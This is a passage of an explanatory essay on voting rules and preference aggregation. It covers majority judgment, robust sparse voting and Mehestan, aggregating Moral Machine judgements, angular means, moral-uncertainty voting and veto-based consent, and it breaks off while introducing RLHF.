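| 10 | 7.75 | 9.25 | B |
| 25 | 9.1 | 9.1 | Tie |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | A |
| All but the middle two (median) | 10 | 9 | A |

The minority gave all of A's low scores and all of B's 10s, so dropping 30 scores at each end removes all of the minority's scores for both options. Trimming treats an extreme score as a sign of error or dishonesty, but honest voters with strong preferences also give extreme scores.

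Sports officials trim scores to protect competitions from biased judges. Balinski and Laraki (2017) report in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* that diving competitions with seven judges drop the two highest and two lowest scores for each dive. That is about 29 per cent of the scores at each end, and trimming that much makes A win in the running example. They also analysed a skating competition in which any one of the nine judges could have secured exactly the order of finish she wanted if total points had decided the result. Losing a strong minority's scores matters less in diving, where judges are supposed to assess the dive and have no stake in the result.

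A gentler cap limits the gap between a voter's scores for two options. If no gap may exceed three points, the 30 voters who prefer B add 90 points to its lead and the 70 who prefer A subtract 70, so B still wins. The minority would need to be more than a quarter of the voters to win, up from a tenth without the cap. With a limit of two points, A wins by 70 to 60.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki's own rule, majority judgment, uses medians of verbal grades. For a large electorate it works as follows.

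1. Each voter answers a precise question about every option, such as what kind of president each candidate would be, by choosing a grade from a common list. Five to seven grades usually suffice.
2. Officials arrange each option's grades from best to worst and find the one in the middle. This is its majority-grade. At least half the voters think the option deserves that grade or better, and at least half think it deserves that grade or worse.
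3. The option with the best majority-grade wins.
4. If two options share the best majority-grade, officials find four percentages: the voters who graded each option above that grade and those who graded it below. The largest of the four decides. If it is a share above the grade, that option wins. If it is a share below, that option loses.

Balinski and Laraki illustrate the tie-break with 737 ballots from a poll before the 2012 French presidential election. François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority-grade of Good. Hollande had 45.05 per cent of his grades above Good and 43.28 per cent below, while Bayrou had 34.06 per cent above and 40.71 per cent below. Hollande finished first because his share above Good was the largest of the four.

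In a small group, majority judgment compares the two middle grades, then the next pair outwards, until it finds a difference. A university jury of six gave one student an Excellent, four Very Goods and a Good. Another student received two Excellents, two Very Goods, a Good and a Passable. Their middle pairs matched, but the next pair was two Very Goods for the first student and an Excellent and a Good for the second. When neither pair is better throughout, the pair with more agreement wins, so the first student ranks higher.

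Its designers prefer medians partly because totals assume that every step on the scale is worth the same, which they doubt. They observe that in diving it is much harder to improve from 9 to 9.5 than from 4.5 to 5. Medians depend only on the order of the grades, so stretching or shrinking the steps can't change the winner. But the rule also ignores the size of a gap. In the running example, A's median would beat B's whether the 70 gave B a 9 or a 1.

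### A test of the claim about Dahl's problem

In 2015, Balinski and Laraki claimed that their approach meets Dahl's requirement that a mild majority should not defeat a strong minority. In 2017, they claimed only that a strong minority "sometimes defeats an apathetic majority".

Suppose the voters in the running example use the seven grades from the French poll: Outstanding, Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair, Poor and To Reject. The 70 voters grade both A and B Good, while the other 30 grade A Poor and B Excellent. Both options have a majority-grade of Good, but the 30 grade B above Good and A below it, so B wins. This is an easy case because the 70 have no preference to overrule. B would also win a majority vote, by 30 to 0.

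If each of the 70 instead prefers A by the smallest step the ballot allows, grading A Very Good and B Good, A's majority-grade rises to Very Good and A wins, however the other 30 vote. If each step counted as one point and the points were added up, B would win by 120 to 70. A would still win under majority-grades if only 31 of the 70 preferred it and the other 39 stayed indifferent, because the 31 who grade A above Good would outnumber both the 30 who grade A below Good and the 30 who grade B above Good.

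If more than half the voters give A the same grade and B the same lower grade, those grades are the medians and A wins however the others vote. A strong minority can therefore defeat a majority that prefers A only if members of that majority differ in the grades they give. Suppose the grades are 2, 1 and 0, and the voters divide as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 voters | 2 | 1 |
| 30 voters | 1 | 0 |
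| 40 voters | 0 | 2 |

B has more 2s than A and fewer 0s, so it wins under majority judgment although 60 voters prefer A. If all 60 had graded A 2 and B 1, A would have won, even though the gap between each voter's two grades would be the same. The minority wins in the first case because the majority's members disagree about how good the two options are, which is unrelated to how strongly they prefer A.

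Balinski and Laraki themselves report an awkward case in which three of seven voters grade one option Excellent and the other Poor, while the remaining four grade the first Fair and the second Good. They say this seems typical of what Dahl had in mind, yet majority judgment sides with the four. It must do so because they prove that majority judgment agrees with majority rule on every polarised pair of options, provided neither rule produces a tie. A pair is polarised if a voter who grades the first option higher than another voter does never grades the second higher than that other voter does. The running example is polarised too, since the 70 grade A higher and B lower than the 30 do.

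They count this as a merit because voters are most tempted to exaggerate when the options are polarised, and majority rule gives them no reason to do so. They also fault Dahl for not saying how large the minority must be and for considering only gaps between two options, when voters could feel strongly or weakly about each option separately. These criticisms of his formulation are fair, but a rule that must follow the majority whenever the options are polarised can't protect strong minorities in general.

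The French poll contains a similar case. Marine Le Pen received Excellent or better from 13.3 per cent of voters, and Philippe Poutou from 1.5 per cent. On a scale from 0 for To Reject to 6 for Outstanding, Le Pen averages 1.73 points and Poutou 1.02, but majority judgment ranks Poutou higher. Both have a majority-grade of Poor, so the tie is broken by the largest of four groups, the voters who graded each candidate above Poor and those who graded each below it. The largest is the 47.63 per cent who rejected Le Pen. The result therefore depends on the number of her opponents and ignores how enthusiastic her supporters were, though some people would welcome it.

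### Exaggeration and the failures of medians

Medians do give voters fewer ways to gain by exaggerating. If one of the 30 lowers A from 1 to 0, A's median stays at 10, because her score was already below it. A voter can never gain by misreporting if she only wants an option's median to be as close as possible to the grade she thinks it deserves.

Voters who care about which option wins can still gain by misreporting their grades. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule satisfying their conditions removes every such incentive, but majority judgment removes some. Suppose A is ahead and a voter prefers B. She can raise B's standing only if she graded B no higher than its majority-grade. She grades A lower than B, and A's majority-grade is at least as high as B's, so her grade for A is already below A's median and she can't pull A down. Under score voting, she could raise B and lower A at the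 same time.

Some evidence suggests that people use middle grades when the stakes are real. In 2015, 16 members of a university council in Paris graded three candidates for a doctoral fellowship A, B or C. They gave 20 As, 12 Bs and 16 Cs, and only five members never gave a B. The result was binding, unlike those of the French election experiments, though a small academic committee may behave differently from an electorate.

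Medians can also go badly wrong. In the following election, 100 of 101 voters prefer A by four points, and B wins.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 voters | 10 | 6 |
| 1 voter | 5 | 6 |
| 50 voters | 4 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 6 |

One voter with a one-point preference has decided the result against everyone else, even though the rule is meant to limit individual influence. This happens because the others' scores for A leave a wide gap in the middle.

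Voting honestly can also hurt a voter's own favourite, which is known as the no-show paradox. Suppose three voters score A at 8, 5 and 1 and B at 9, 4 and 4, so A wins with a median of 5 against B's 4. Two more voters then each give A a 10 and B a 9. The medians rise to 8 for A and 9 for B, so B wins. The two newcomers prefer A, which would have won if they had stayed at home. Balinski and Laraki accept that majority judgment has this flaw and that, among rules based on grades, only those that add points avoid it. They reply that the paradox is rare and matters much less than exaggeration.

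### Robust Sparse Voting

Medians offer even less protection when few people score each option. A video platform has far more videos than any person could rate. The only person to score a particular video may be trying to promote it, and her score is then both the video's mean and its median.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a limit that holds however few people vote. A rule is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if, for any set of ballots, any voter and any option,

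|result with her ballot − result without it| ≤ *L*.

The designer chooses *L*, the most that one voter can change an option's result, so a group of *F* voters can change it by at most *F* × *L*. Neither the mean nor the median meets this limit for any *L*. When the other voters split evenly between 0 and 2*L*, one more voter can move the median by 2*L*.

Allouah and colleagues change the median so that it does meet the condition. Their version, the quadratically regularised median, is the number *z* that minimises

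*z*² / (2*L*) + the sum of the distances between *z* and each voter's score.

The sum alone is smallest at the median. We can think of each voter as pulling *z* towards her score with one unit of force, however far her score is from *z*. The first term pulls *z* back towards 0 with a force of *z* / *L*. A lone voter who reports a million therefore moves the result only to *L*, where the two forces balance. Ten such voters move it to 10*L*.

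B wins the running example under this rule when *L* is 0.1. Between 1 and 10, the 70 voters pull A's result up and the 30 pull it down, which leaves a net upward force of 40 and a result of 40 × 0.1 = 4. All 100 voters pull B's result up until it reaches 9. When *L* is 1, the pull towards 0 is too weak to change the outcome, and A wins 10 to 9, as it does under the ordinary median.

B's win at the lower value doesn't mean that the rule counts strength of preference. If the 30 had given A an 8, A would have had the higher total, by 940 to 930, but B would still have won by 9 to 8. The result also depends on where zero is set. If we subtract 5 from every score, so that the rule pulls results towards the middle of the scale, A and B tie.

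### Rescaling from a few shared options

Allouah and colleagues' full method, Mehestan, also has to deal with voters who use the scale differently. A harsh reviewer's 6 may mean the same as a generous reviewer's 9. Range normalisation doesn't solve this when people score different options, because it gives the top score of 1 to the best video each person has scored, even if that person has seen only bad ones.

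In an example from the paper, everyone agrees that four options are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score only the first three, and the other half score only the last three on a different scale. Range normalisation gives these results:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the voters | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | – |
| Second half | – | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

For the two options that both halves scored, the second half's scores are 1/3 too low compared with the first half's. Adding 1/3 to all of the second half's scores puts the four options at 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which are in the right proportions.

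Mehestan makes corrections of this kind in four steps.

1. It range-normalises each voter's scores over the options she rated.
2. It compares her gaps with those of every other voter who rated at least two of the same options, as long as neither voter rated those two options equally. Each comparison suggests a number by which to multiply her scores, and the method combines the suggestions.
3. It compares the levels of her scores with other voters' on shared options, and combines the differences into a number to add to her scores.
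4. It combines everyone's adjusted scores for each option with the regularised median.

A dishonest voter could attack the second and third steps by distorting other people's scales. Mehestan therefore combines the suggestions with a mean that pulls in any value too far from the centre. The permitted distance grows with the number of voters, so in a large group of honest voters this becomes the ordinary mean. Each step uses a limit of *L* / 7 to keep their combined effect below *L*.

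Allouah and colleagues prove that the complete method is *L*-Lipschitz resilient. They also prove that it recovers the voters' shared preferences, up to the choice of zero and unit, under three conditions:

- All voters have the same underlying preferences and differ only in their scales and in which options they rate.
- Every two voters have rated at least two options in common, and neither gave those two options equal scores.
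- Enough voters have rated each option. A sufficient number is (8 / *L*) × (largest gap / smallest gap)², where the gaps are those between options of different value.

For the four options above, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the formula gives 128 / *L* voters for each option, or 1,280 when *L* is 0.1. Halving *L* halves the influence a liar can have but doubles the number of honest voters the guarantee requires. Allouah and colleagues don't know whether a better method could avoid this trade-off.

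The first condition is the most restrictive, since a strong minority exists only where people disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no resilient rule can be guaranteed to recover even the preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active voters. The theorem shows that Mehestan can correct for differences in scale, but it doesn't cover how Mehestan should settle a conflict between the 70 and the 30.

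### Simulations and Tournesol

The main experiments simulate 150 voters and 300 options. The honest voters share the same true scores, but each reports them on a random scale of their own and rates only a small proportion of the options. To make the task harder, half of these voters skip the best fifth of the options and the other half skip the worst fifth. Allouah and colleagues measure the correlation between each method's results and the true scores, averaged over 20 runs.

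An ordinary median did poorly throughout. Unlike a median of range-normalised scores, Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters rated enough options. But it did worse than that median when voters rated very few options, probably because too few voters had rated the same ones. Setting *L* at 0.1 instead of leaving it unlimited made little difference when everyone was honest.

When liars joined, Mehestan with *L* at 0.1 tolerated them better than the unlimited version, which did badly. The liars all submitted the same random scores for every option, while honest voters rated only about 8 per cent of the options. With *L* at 0.1, the formula requires at least 80 voters per option, but only about 12 honest voters rated each one, so the method works in some cases that the theorem doesn't cover. Since the honest voters agreed about everything, the results don't show how a minority with strong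 preferences would fare.

Lê-Nguyên Hoang, who co-wrote the paper, belongs to the Tournesol Association, whose platform collects the public's judgements of online videos to recommend the best ones. The paper cites a 2022 description of Tournesol by Beylerian and colleagues when discussing two practical changes to the method. Comparing every pair of voters on every pair of options takes a lot of computing, so a platform can recalculate voters' scales occasionally and assume that the scales change slowly in between. It can also give voters different weights, so that a voter with a tenth of the normal weight can change a result by at most a tenth of *L*. The simulations support the general approach, but they don't measure how well it works with Tournesol's users.

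### Honest voters and coordinated groups

A cap applies equally to honest and dishonest voters, because the rule uses only their ballots. If a nurse is the only person to rate a video that gives dangerous medical advice, she can lower its result by at most *L*, the same limit that applies to a troll who attacks a good video nobody else has rated. Five patients who depend on a clinic can together raise its result by at most 5*L*, however badly they need it.

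A designer can choose the cap according to which mistake would do more harm. Lies are a serious danger on an open platform where anyone can create an account, so a small *L* makes sense there. In a village meeting where people know who uses the clinic, ignoring the patients is the greater danger. The bounded scale of ordinary score voting, or a limit of three points on each gap, would give a minority with strong preferences more influence there.

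Limiting each person's influence doesn't prevent a group from changing the result. Under ordinary score voting, each member of the majority who exaggerates lowers B's mean by only 0.09 points, yet 23 of them are enough to make A win. A median is harder for a small group to move than a mean when most scores are close together, but a few voters can move it a long way when the other scores form two groups that are far apart.

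Fake accounts make groups easy to assemble. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. If *L* is 0.01, a thousand accounts can still move a result by up to 10 points. Reducing *L* to 0.001 would mean attackers need 10,000 accounts to do the same, but it would also cut each honest voter's maximum influence by nine-tenths. Where accounts are easy to create, checking that each one belongs to a different person, or giving unverified accounts less weight, limits attackers without weakening everyone else.

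## Combining people's moral judgements into one rule for a machine

The rules described so far settle one vote at a time, but a machine that makes moral choices needs a rule for thousands of cases that no voter has seen. Researchers have therefore tried to learn each person's moral preferences from a small sample of cases and then combine those preferences, usually by averaging.

### A model of each respondent

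The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session contains 13 dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses about 18 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could choose for the car. The system works in four steps.

1. Each person compares pairs of outcomes. An outcome consists of 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 types (such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs) and how many there are in total.
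2. The system estimates how much weight each person gives to each number. A person's utility for an outcome is the sum of the 23 numbers multiplied by their weights.
3. It averages everyone's weights. This happens in advance, because a car has no time to consult a million models in an emergency.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it picks the outcome with the highest utility under the average weights.

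The car would use the last step only if it could not avoid the harm and the law did not settle the matter.

Averaging the weights gives each outcome its average utility, so the method is score voting with predicted scores. People using the website never report how strongly they feel. The system estimates this from how consistent their choices are, assuming that those choices contain random errors. The probability that someone picks X over Z is Φ(*u*(X) − *u*(Z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. She picks X half the time if the gap in utility is 0, 84 per cent of the time if it is 1 and 98 per cent if it is 2. The system therefore estimates a small gap for someone who agonises over a dilemma and answers differently each time, even if the choice matters enormously to her.

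Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights, and the resulting model gives a probability for every ranking of the options. They treat each probability as the share of society with that ranking, and prove that plurality, Borda and most other familiar voting rules then pick the option with the highest average utility.

The rules agree only because people's utilities are averaged before the rules are applied. In the running example, the average utilities are 7.3 for A and 9.3 for B. By the formula above, about 98 per cent of a society with those utilities would prefer B, so even a majority vote elects B, although 70 of the 100 real voters prefer A.

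Such reversals seem rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with those of the Borda count, using rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent of tests with ten. Borda is equivalent to majority rule when there are two options, so averaging overruled the majority in at most about 2 per cent of those tests.

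### How many disputes a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does to a minority whose views really differ from the majority's. They imagine a majority and a minority, each with identical members. Each group reports its weights as a vector of length 1, so the groups' vectors can differ only in direction. If the options are equally likely to lie in any direction, the share of pairs on which the groups disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180°.

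Their formula gives these results for a minority of 30 per cent when both groups are honest:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30 per cent of the disputes, and its share falls as the groups move further apart.

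Giving every arrow the same length has the same effect as variance normalisation over all the options, so a group gains nothing by caring more about everything. It can still care more about some disputes than others, which explains the table. The minority wins a dispute when its gap is more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times the majority's. In the running example its gap is nine times as large, so it wins. But when the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the two groups' gaps are about the same size in most disputes, so the minority rarely wins.

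Feffer and colleagues count how many disputes each group wins, regardless of the stakes, and by that measure the minority does badly. But if both groups are honest, averaging always picks the option with the higher total of normalised utilities, so someone who accepts the argument from equal interests has little reason to object. The minority's losses are a stronger objection when one rule governs every case for years, because a minority at 180° to the majority never gets its way.

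Strategic reporting makes the minority's position much worse. Suppose the groups are at 90° and the minority is honest. If the majority is honest too, the average lies 23° from the majority's arrow. But if the majority turns its reported arrow about 25° further away from the minority's, the average matches the majority's true preferences exactly, and the minority loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports.

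They then look for equilibria, pairs of reports where neither group can do better by changing its own. In every equilibrium where neither group chooses its report at random, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 30 per cent, such an equilibrium exists when the angle is less than about 155°. At larger angles, at least one group can always do better by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to conspire, as long as they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average.

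Taking the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A random dictatorship also rewards honesty and gives the minority its 30 per cent, but one randomly chosen person would decide the ethics of every car.

### Averaging angles

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, find a fixed rule that gives the minority a proportional share without a lottery. They replace the ordinary average with the angular mean, the direction that minimises the sum of

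(group's share of the population) × (angle between the rule and the group's arrow)².

Suppose the two groups are separated by an angle *t* and the rule lies at an angle *x* from the majority. The sum is then 0.7*x*² + 0.3(*t* − *x*)², which is smallest when *x* is 0.3*t*. The minority therefore wins 30 per cent of the disputes, whatever the value of *t*.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, a group with a share *s* of the population is never more than (1 − *s*) × 180° from the angular mean. They show that if a group were further away, moving the rule around to the group's other side would reduce the sum. If the options are equally likely to lie in any direction, each group therefore agrees with the rule on at least a share *s* of all pairs.

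That guarantee includes pairs on which everyone agrees, so it can be easy to meet. At 90°, the two groups agree on half of all pairs, so a rule that always follows the majority agrees with the minority 50 per cent of the time, well above the 30 per cent guarantee. The guarantee rules out always following the majority only if the two groups disagree on more than 70 per cent of pairs.

Proportional influence can also lower the total. At 150°, the angular mean lets the minority win whenever its gap is more than about 1.4 times the majority's, compared with 2.3 times under ordinary averaging. If 30 people each have a gap of two and the other 70 each have a gap of one, the minority wins although its total gap is 60 and the majority's is 70. The angular mean therefore protects minorities that don't feel strongly enough to win under honest score voting.

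A majority can also manipulate the angular mean. When the two groups' arrows are 90° apart and everyone reports honestly, the rule lies 27° from the majority's arrow. If the majority reports an arrow turned 39° further away from the minority, the rule moves to the majority's true position and the minority again loses every dispute.

Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality within every batch of options, as opposed to on average over many batches. If the options in a batch lie almost on a straight line, groups with opposite views rank them in opposite orders, and any fixed set of weights produces one order or the other. The problem shrinks as batches get larger.

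They tested several rules on data from the Moral Machine, a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, and a food charity. On the original data, the rules gave nearly identical results because people's views were similar. The average angle between two people in the Moral Machine sample was only 21°, and the largest was 54°. Baharav and colleagues then kept only the two features that made people's views differ most. Their figures imply that the person who agreed least with each rule agreed with it on about these shares of pairs:

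| Data | All features, every rule | Two features: ordinary average | Two features: angular mean | Two features: Borda | Two features: sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine (137 people) | 81% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidneys (404 people) | 33% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |
| Food charity (19 people) | 58% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |

The angular mean met its guarantee each time, but the guarantee for one person in 137 is less than 1 per cent, so a rule can meet it while agreeing with that person on only 1.4 per cent of pairs. Sequential Borda did much better. It places one option at a time and reduces the weight of the voters who helped that option win, so others have more say over the next. It adjusts to each batch, so there is no single set of weights to inspect in advance.

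### Votes on behalf of moral theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give the votes to moral theories instead of people. They train a program that learns by trial and error to act in simple versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts or stops it. Each theory's vote has a weight equal to the theory's credence. They suggest that a survey could set the credences, in which case a theory with 30 per cent support would count as much as 30 of 100 voters.

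They compare two ways of voting. Under Nash voting, each theory gets an equal budget to spend for or against actions over a series of decisions, and the program learns how each theory should spend its budget to get the results that theory ranks highest. Variance voting calculates how good each action is according to each theory, rescales these values so that they vary equally for every theory, and adds them up for each action. The variance is averaged over the situations the program meets, so a theory can have more at stake in one decision than in another.

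With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won a single trolley problem however many lives were at stake, because each theory did best by spending its whole budget on the action it preferred. Voters under score voting likewise do best by using the ends of the scale. When the program faced two dilemmas in a row and didn't know how serious the second would be, it learned to save votes in less serious cases. Variance voting took the stakes into account even in a single decision.

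A second experiment offers a compromise. The program can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. If that group has ten people, the theories value the actions as follows:

| | Push the man | Divert towards two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Theory that forbids causing harm | −4 | −1 | 0 |

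Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice, and Nash voting almost never chose it. Variance voting chose it when the theories had similar credences. If we equalise the variance over just these three actions, diverting wins whenever the utilitarian theory's credence is between 23 and 88 per cent. So 30 per cent credence in either theory is enough to keep the other's first choice from winning.

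But an option that neither theory would choose can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the program can either divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit ten. If the two theories' values are scaled to have equal variance over these actions, the program diverts the trolley when the utilitarian theory has more than 50 per cent credence. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the other. This increases the variance of the utilitarian values so much that the theory needs more than 77 per cent credence for the program to divert the trolley. In their experiments, they observed the same effect on variance voting but none on Nash voting.

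Variance voting did better on stakes and compromise because the program calculated each theory's values and no votes were chosen tactically. When people supply the values, they are more likely to use tactics like those seen under Nash voting.

### Consent and the power to block

A machine may also need a rule for deciding which actions are acceptable at all before choosing the best one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group can give or withhold consent. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency funded the work as part of a project on safety preferences for AI systems. In the paper's model, each person gives every option a utility and says which options are acceptable. The group may then consent to any number of options, including none.

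Of the several rules Dong and colleagues consider, the two that protect minorities use only people's rankings and approvals. Under the disapproval veto core, a group of *s* people out of *n* can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer a share of the options greater than 1 − *s*/*n* to it. For example, suppose 30 people out of 100 agree on their ranking of ten options and disapprove of the bottom two. They can block both, because they prefer more than 70 per cent of the options to each.

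The approval-weighted veto core divides *s* by the number of people who approve of the option, instead of by *n*. If the other 70 approve of it, the 30 have a blocking power of 30/70, or 43 per cent, so they can block their bottom four options out of ten. The rule also blocks every option that more people reject than approve of, because the ratio is then greater than 1.

These vetoes protect a minority without comparing anyone's utilities. People who find an option slightly unacceptable have the same power to block it as people who find it monstrous, provided their rankings and approvals are the same. Very small groups get little protection. Five patients out of 100 can't block even the worst of ten options if everyone else approves of it, however much it would harm them.

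The power to block also depends on the list of options. Suppose the 30 can block an option that they all rank ninth out of ten. If someone adds ten options that the 30 like even less, they prefer only eight of the 20 options to it, or 40 per cent, and can no longer block it under either rule. A planner could therefore weaken the veto by adding options that nobody wants.

A strong veto can also block every option. Suppose the group in the earlier temple example has ten proposals, four that keep the temple open and six that close it. If the 30 zealots who want it closed reject the first four and the other 70 people reject the other six, the approval-weighted rule blocks all ten. A chatbot could then decline to answer, but a car with failed brakes has to do something.

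Dong and colleagues also propose a rule that compares options in pairs. A voter who approves of only one of the two counts for that option. If she disapproves of both, she counts for the one she ranks higher, and if she approves of both, she doesn't count. Suppose everyone in the running example approves of options they score above 5. All 100 then approve of B, but only 70 approve of A, so B beats A by 30 to 0 and is the only option to receive consent. B wins because the majority finds it acceptable and the minority finds A unacceptable, not because of the exact gaps between scores. If more than 30 of the 70 withdrew their approval from B, A would win instead.

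They tested the rules on five datasets. One contains 319 sets of four AI-written answers to ethical questions, which people ranked and could mark as unacceptable. The table gives the number of cases in which a rule accepted at least one option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core.

| | AI answers (319) | Artificial elections (600) | Kidneys (60) | Moral Machine (60) |
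|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the people approve | 50 | 115 | 37 | 0 |
| Average utility is above the average approval threshold | 12 | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| Either veto core | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule adapts relative utilitarianism to questions of consent. It left fewer minorities unprotected than counting approvals did, which suggests that using utilities often helps people a majority would overlook. But it still failed in nearly half of the kidney cases. The disapproval veto core had a different weakness. In all 60 kidney and all 60 Moral Machine cases, it accepted at least one option that fewer than half the people approved of.

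Dong and colleagues assume people are truthful. But a voter who wants to block an option she finds tolerable can mark it as unacceptable, and such misreporting may matter more when the results control what a machine is allowed to do.

### Which compromise people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked Americans which way of combining preferences they found most acceptable. Participants read about three groups of equal size and three health proposals, which might shorten waiting times or add years of life, and chose the "best compromise". The study mainly compared the sum of the groups' utilities with the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities together.

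For example, one proposal gives the groups benefits of 1, 101 and 101, and another gives each of them 51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), and the second has the higher product (about 133,000 against 10,000). When the two methods disagreed, between 54 and 76 per cent of responses favoured the product, depending on which charts, if any, participants saw, and 11 to 18 per cent favoured the sum.

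In this example, the group that would be left with 1 loses 50 units compared with the equal proposal, while each of the other two gains 50. The minority's gap is no larger than anyone else's, so score voting would overrule it. If people protect that group anyway, they care about how badly off it would be, not just the size of its loss. The wording may have encouraged them to protect it, since equal shares sound more like a compromise than leaving one group with almost nothing. The proposals also concerned benefits, so the answers may not apply to disputes about right and wrong.

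B also wins in the running example if we use the Nash product, which multiplies the voters' utilities together. This method favours a minority facing a very bad outcome even more than adding does. If each majority voter's utilities are 10 for A and 9 for B, and each minority voter's are 1 and 10, B wins when the minority makes up more than 4.4 per cent of the voters, compared with 10 per cent when we add. Five patients with those utilities would therefore keep their clinic open.

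Another advantage of the product is that multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number never changes the winner, so different people's utilities don't need a common unit. Unlike a sum, however, the product needs a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to everyone's utilities, for example, raises the threshold from 4.4 to 7.9 per cent.

Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to language models. When the two methods disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more often than people did. When the methods agreed, GPT-4 often did no better than chance on the main set of scenarios, though it did better on a second set with more varied numbers. Claude 3 performed similarly, and smaller models matched people's choices less well. These results give little reason to let models of that generation choose compromises on people's behalf.

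The choice of method matters more for some decisions than for others. Moore and colleagues found that the sum and the product led to different choices in about 15 per cent of cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine.

### Whether an average can be right

Critics object that a survey measures what people think is right, which may not be what is right. If most people shared a prejudice, averaging their answers would build it into every car. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they ask whether gender and profession should help decide who lives.

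They reply that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries without agreeing, while a machine may have to act now. They also present the vote as a fallback. Engineers could add legal or ethical principles over time, such as a ban on considering gender, and the vote would settle only the cases those principles leave open. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but someone still has to choose the principles, and averaging opinions can't show that the choice is right.

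Another reply, taken from Conitzer and colleagues, is that combining many people's views may cancel out individual moral mistakes. But this doesn't help with a prejudice that most of those people share.

Averaging can also misrepresent people who believe that a feature should never count. Suppose 70 of 100 people think it would be wrong to decide who lives by gender, so they answer at random when the two groups differ only in gender. The system gives them a weight of zero for gender, as if they didn't care about it. If the other 30 slightly prefer to save women, the average weight favours women, and the car saves the woman whenever all else is equal. The minority's slight preference overrides the majority's strong moral conviction because a weight can't represent the view that a feature must not be used.

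Defenders can instead argue from fairness that people should accept the rule, even if it is sometimes wrong, because they had an equal say in making it. This argument depends on who took part and whether the rule treats them fairly. Visitors to a website may not be the people the cars will endanger, and Feffer and colleagues cite a study in which Swiss residents' views differed from those in other countries. A minority that loses every dispute also has little reason to regard its say as equal. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend discussion as well as voting, so that people can hear one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds.

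### Unreliable answers

Even a fair method of averaging depends on knowing people's moral preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some Moral Machine visitors were poorly informed or answered too quickly, which can make their answers inconsistent. Each visitor also gave only about 14 answers, very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with ten features, the system picked the right winner in 84 per cent of cases after 30 answers from each voter and in 92 per cent after 100.

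The way researchers present a question can also change the answer. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, support for the Nash product was much lower when participants saw only numbers than when they also saw charts. This suggests that some answers depended on how easily participants could understand the choice. Different people took part in each version, so the result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

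Noothigattu and colleagues expect averaging over many people to cancel out much of the noise. That is reasonable for random slips, but a confusing question can push everyone's answers in the same direction. They also point to later work that estimates each person's weights more accurately by assuming they all come from a common distribution. This lets the system use other people's answers to fill gaps in one person's, but it may make members of a minority look more like the majority than they are.

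Asking each person more questions reduces that risk. When researchers applied the method at 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, they consulted a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. These people knew the work well and had a stake in the result, which may also have made them answer more carefully than visitors to a website.

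## Pairwise comparisons in the training of language models

The food charity collected enough answers from each person to model her preferences separately, then averaged the models. Developers of language models also use people's choices between pairs of options, but they usually pool everyone's choices and fit one set of scores to them. The strength of a person's preference can then affect the result only through how often she picks one option over another.

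### One reward for everyone

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as having three stages.

1. People, here called raters, see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number called its reward. They adjust the rewards until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
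3. They train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

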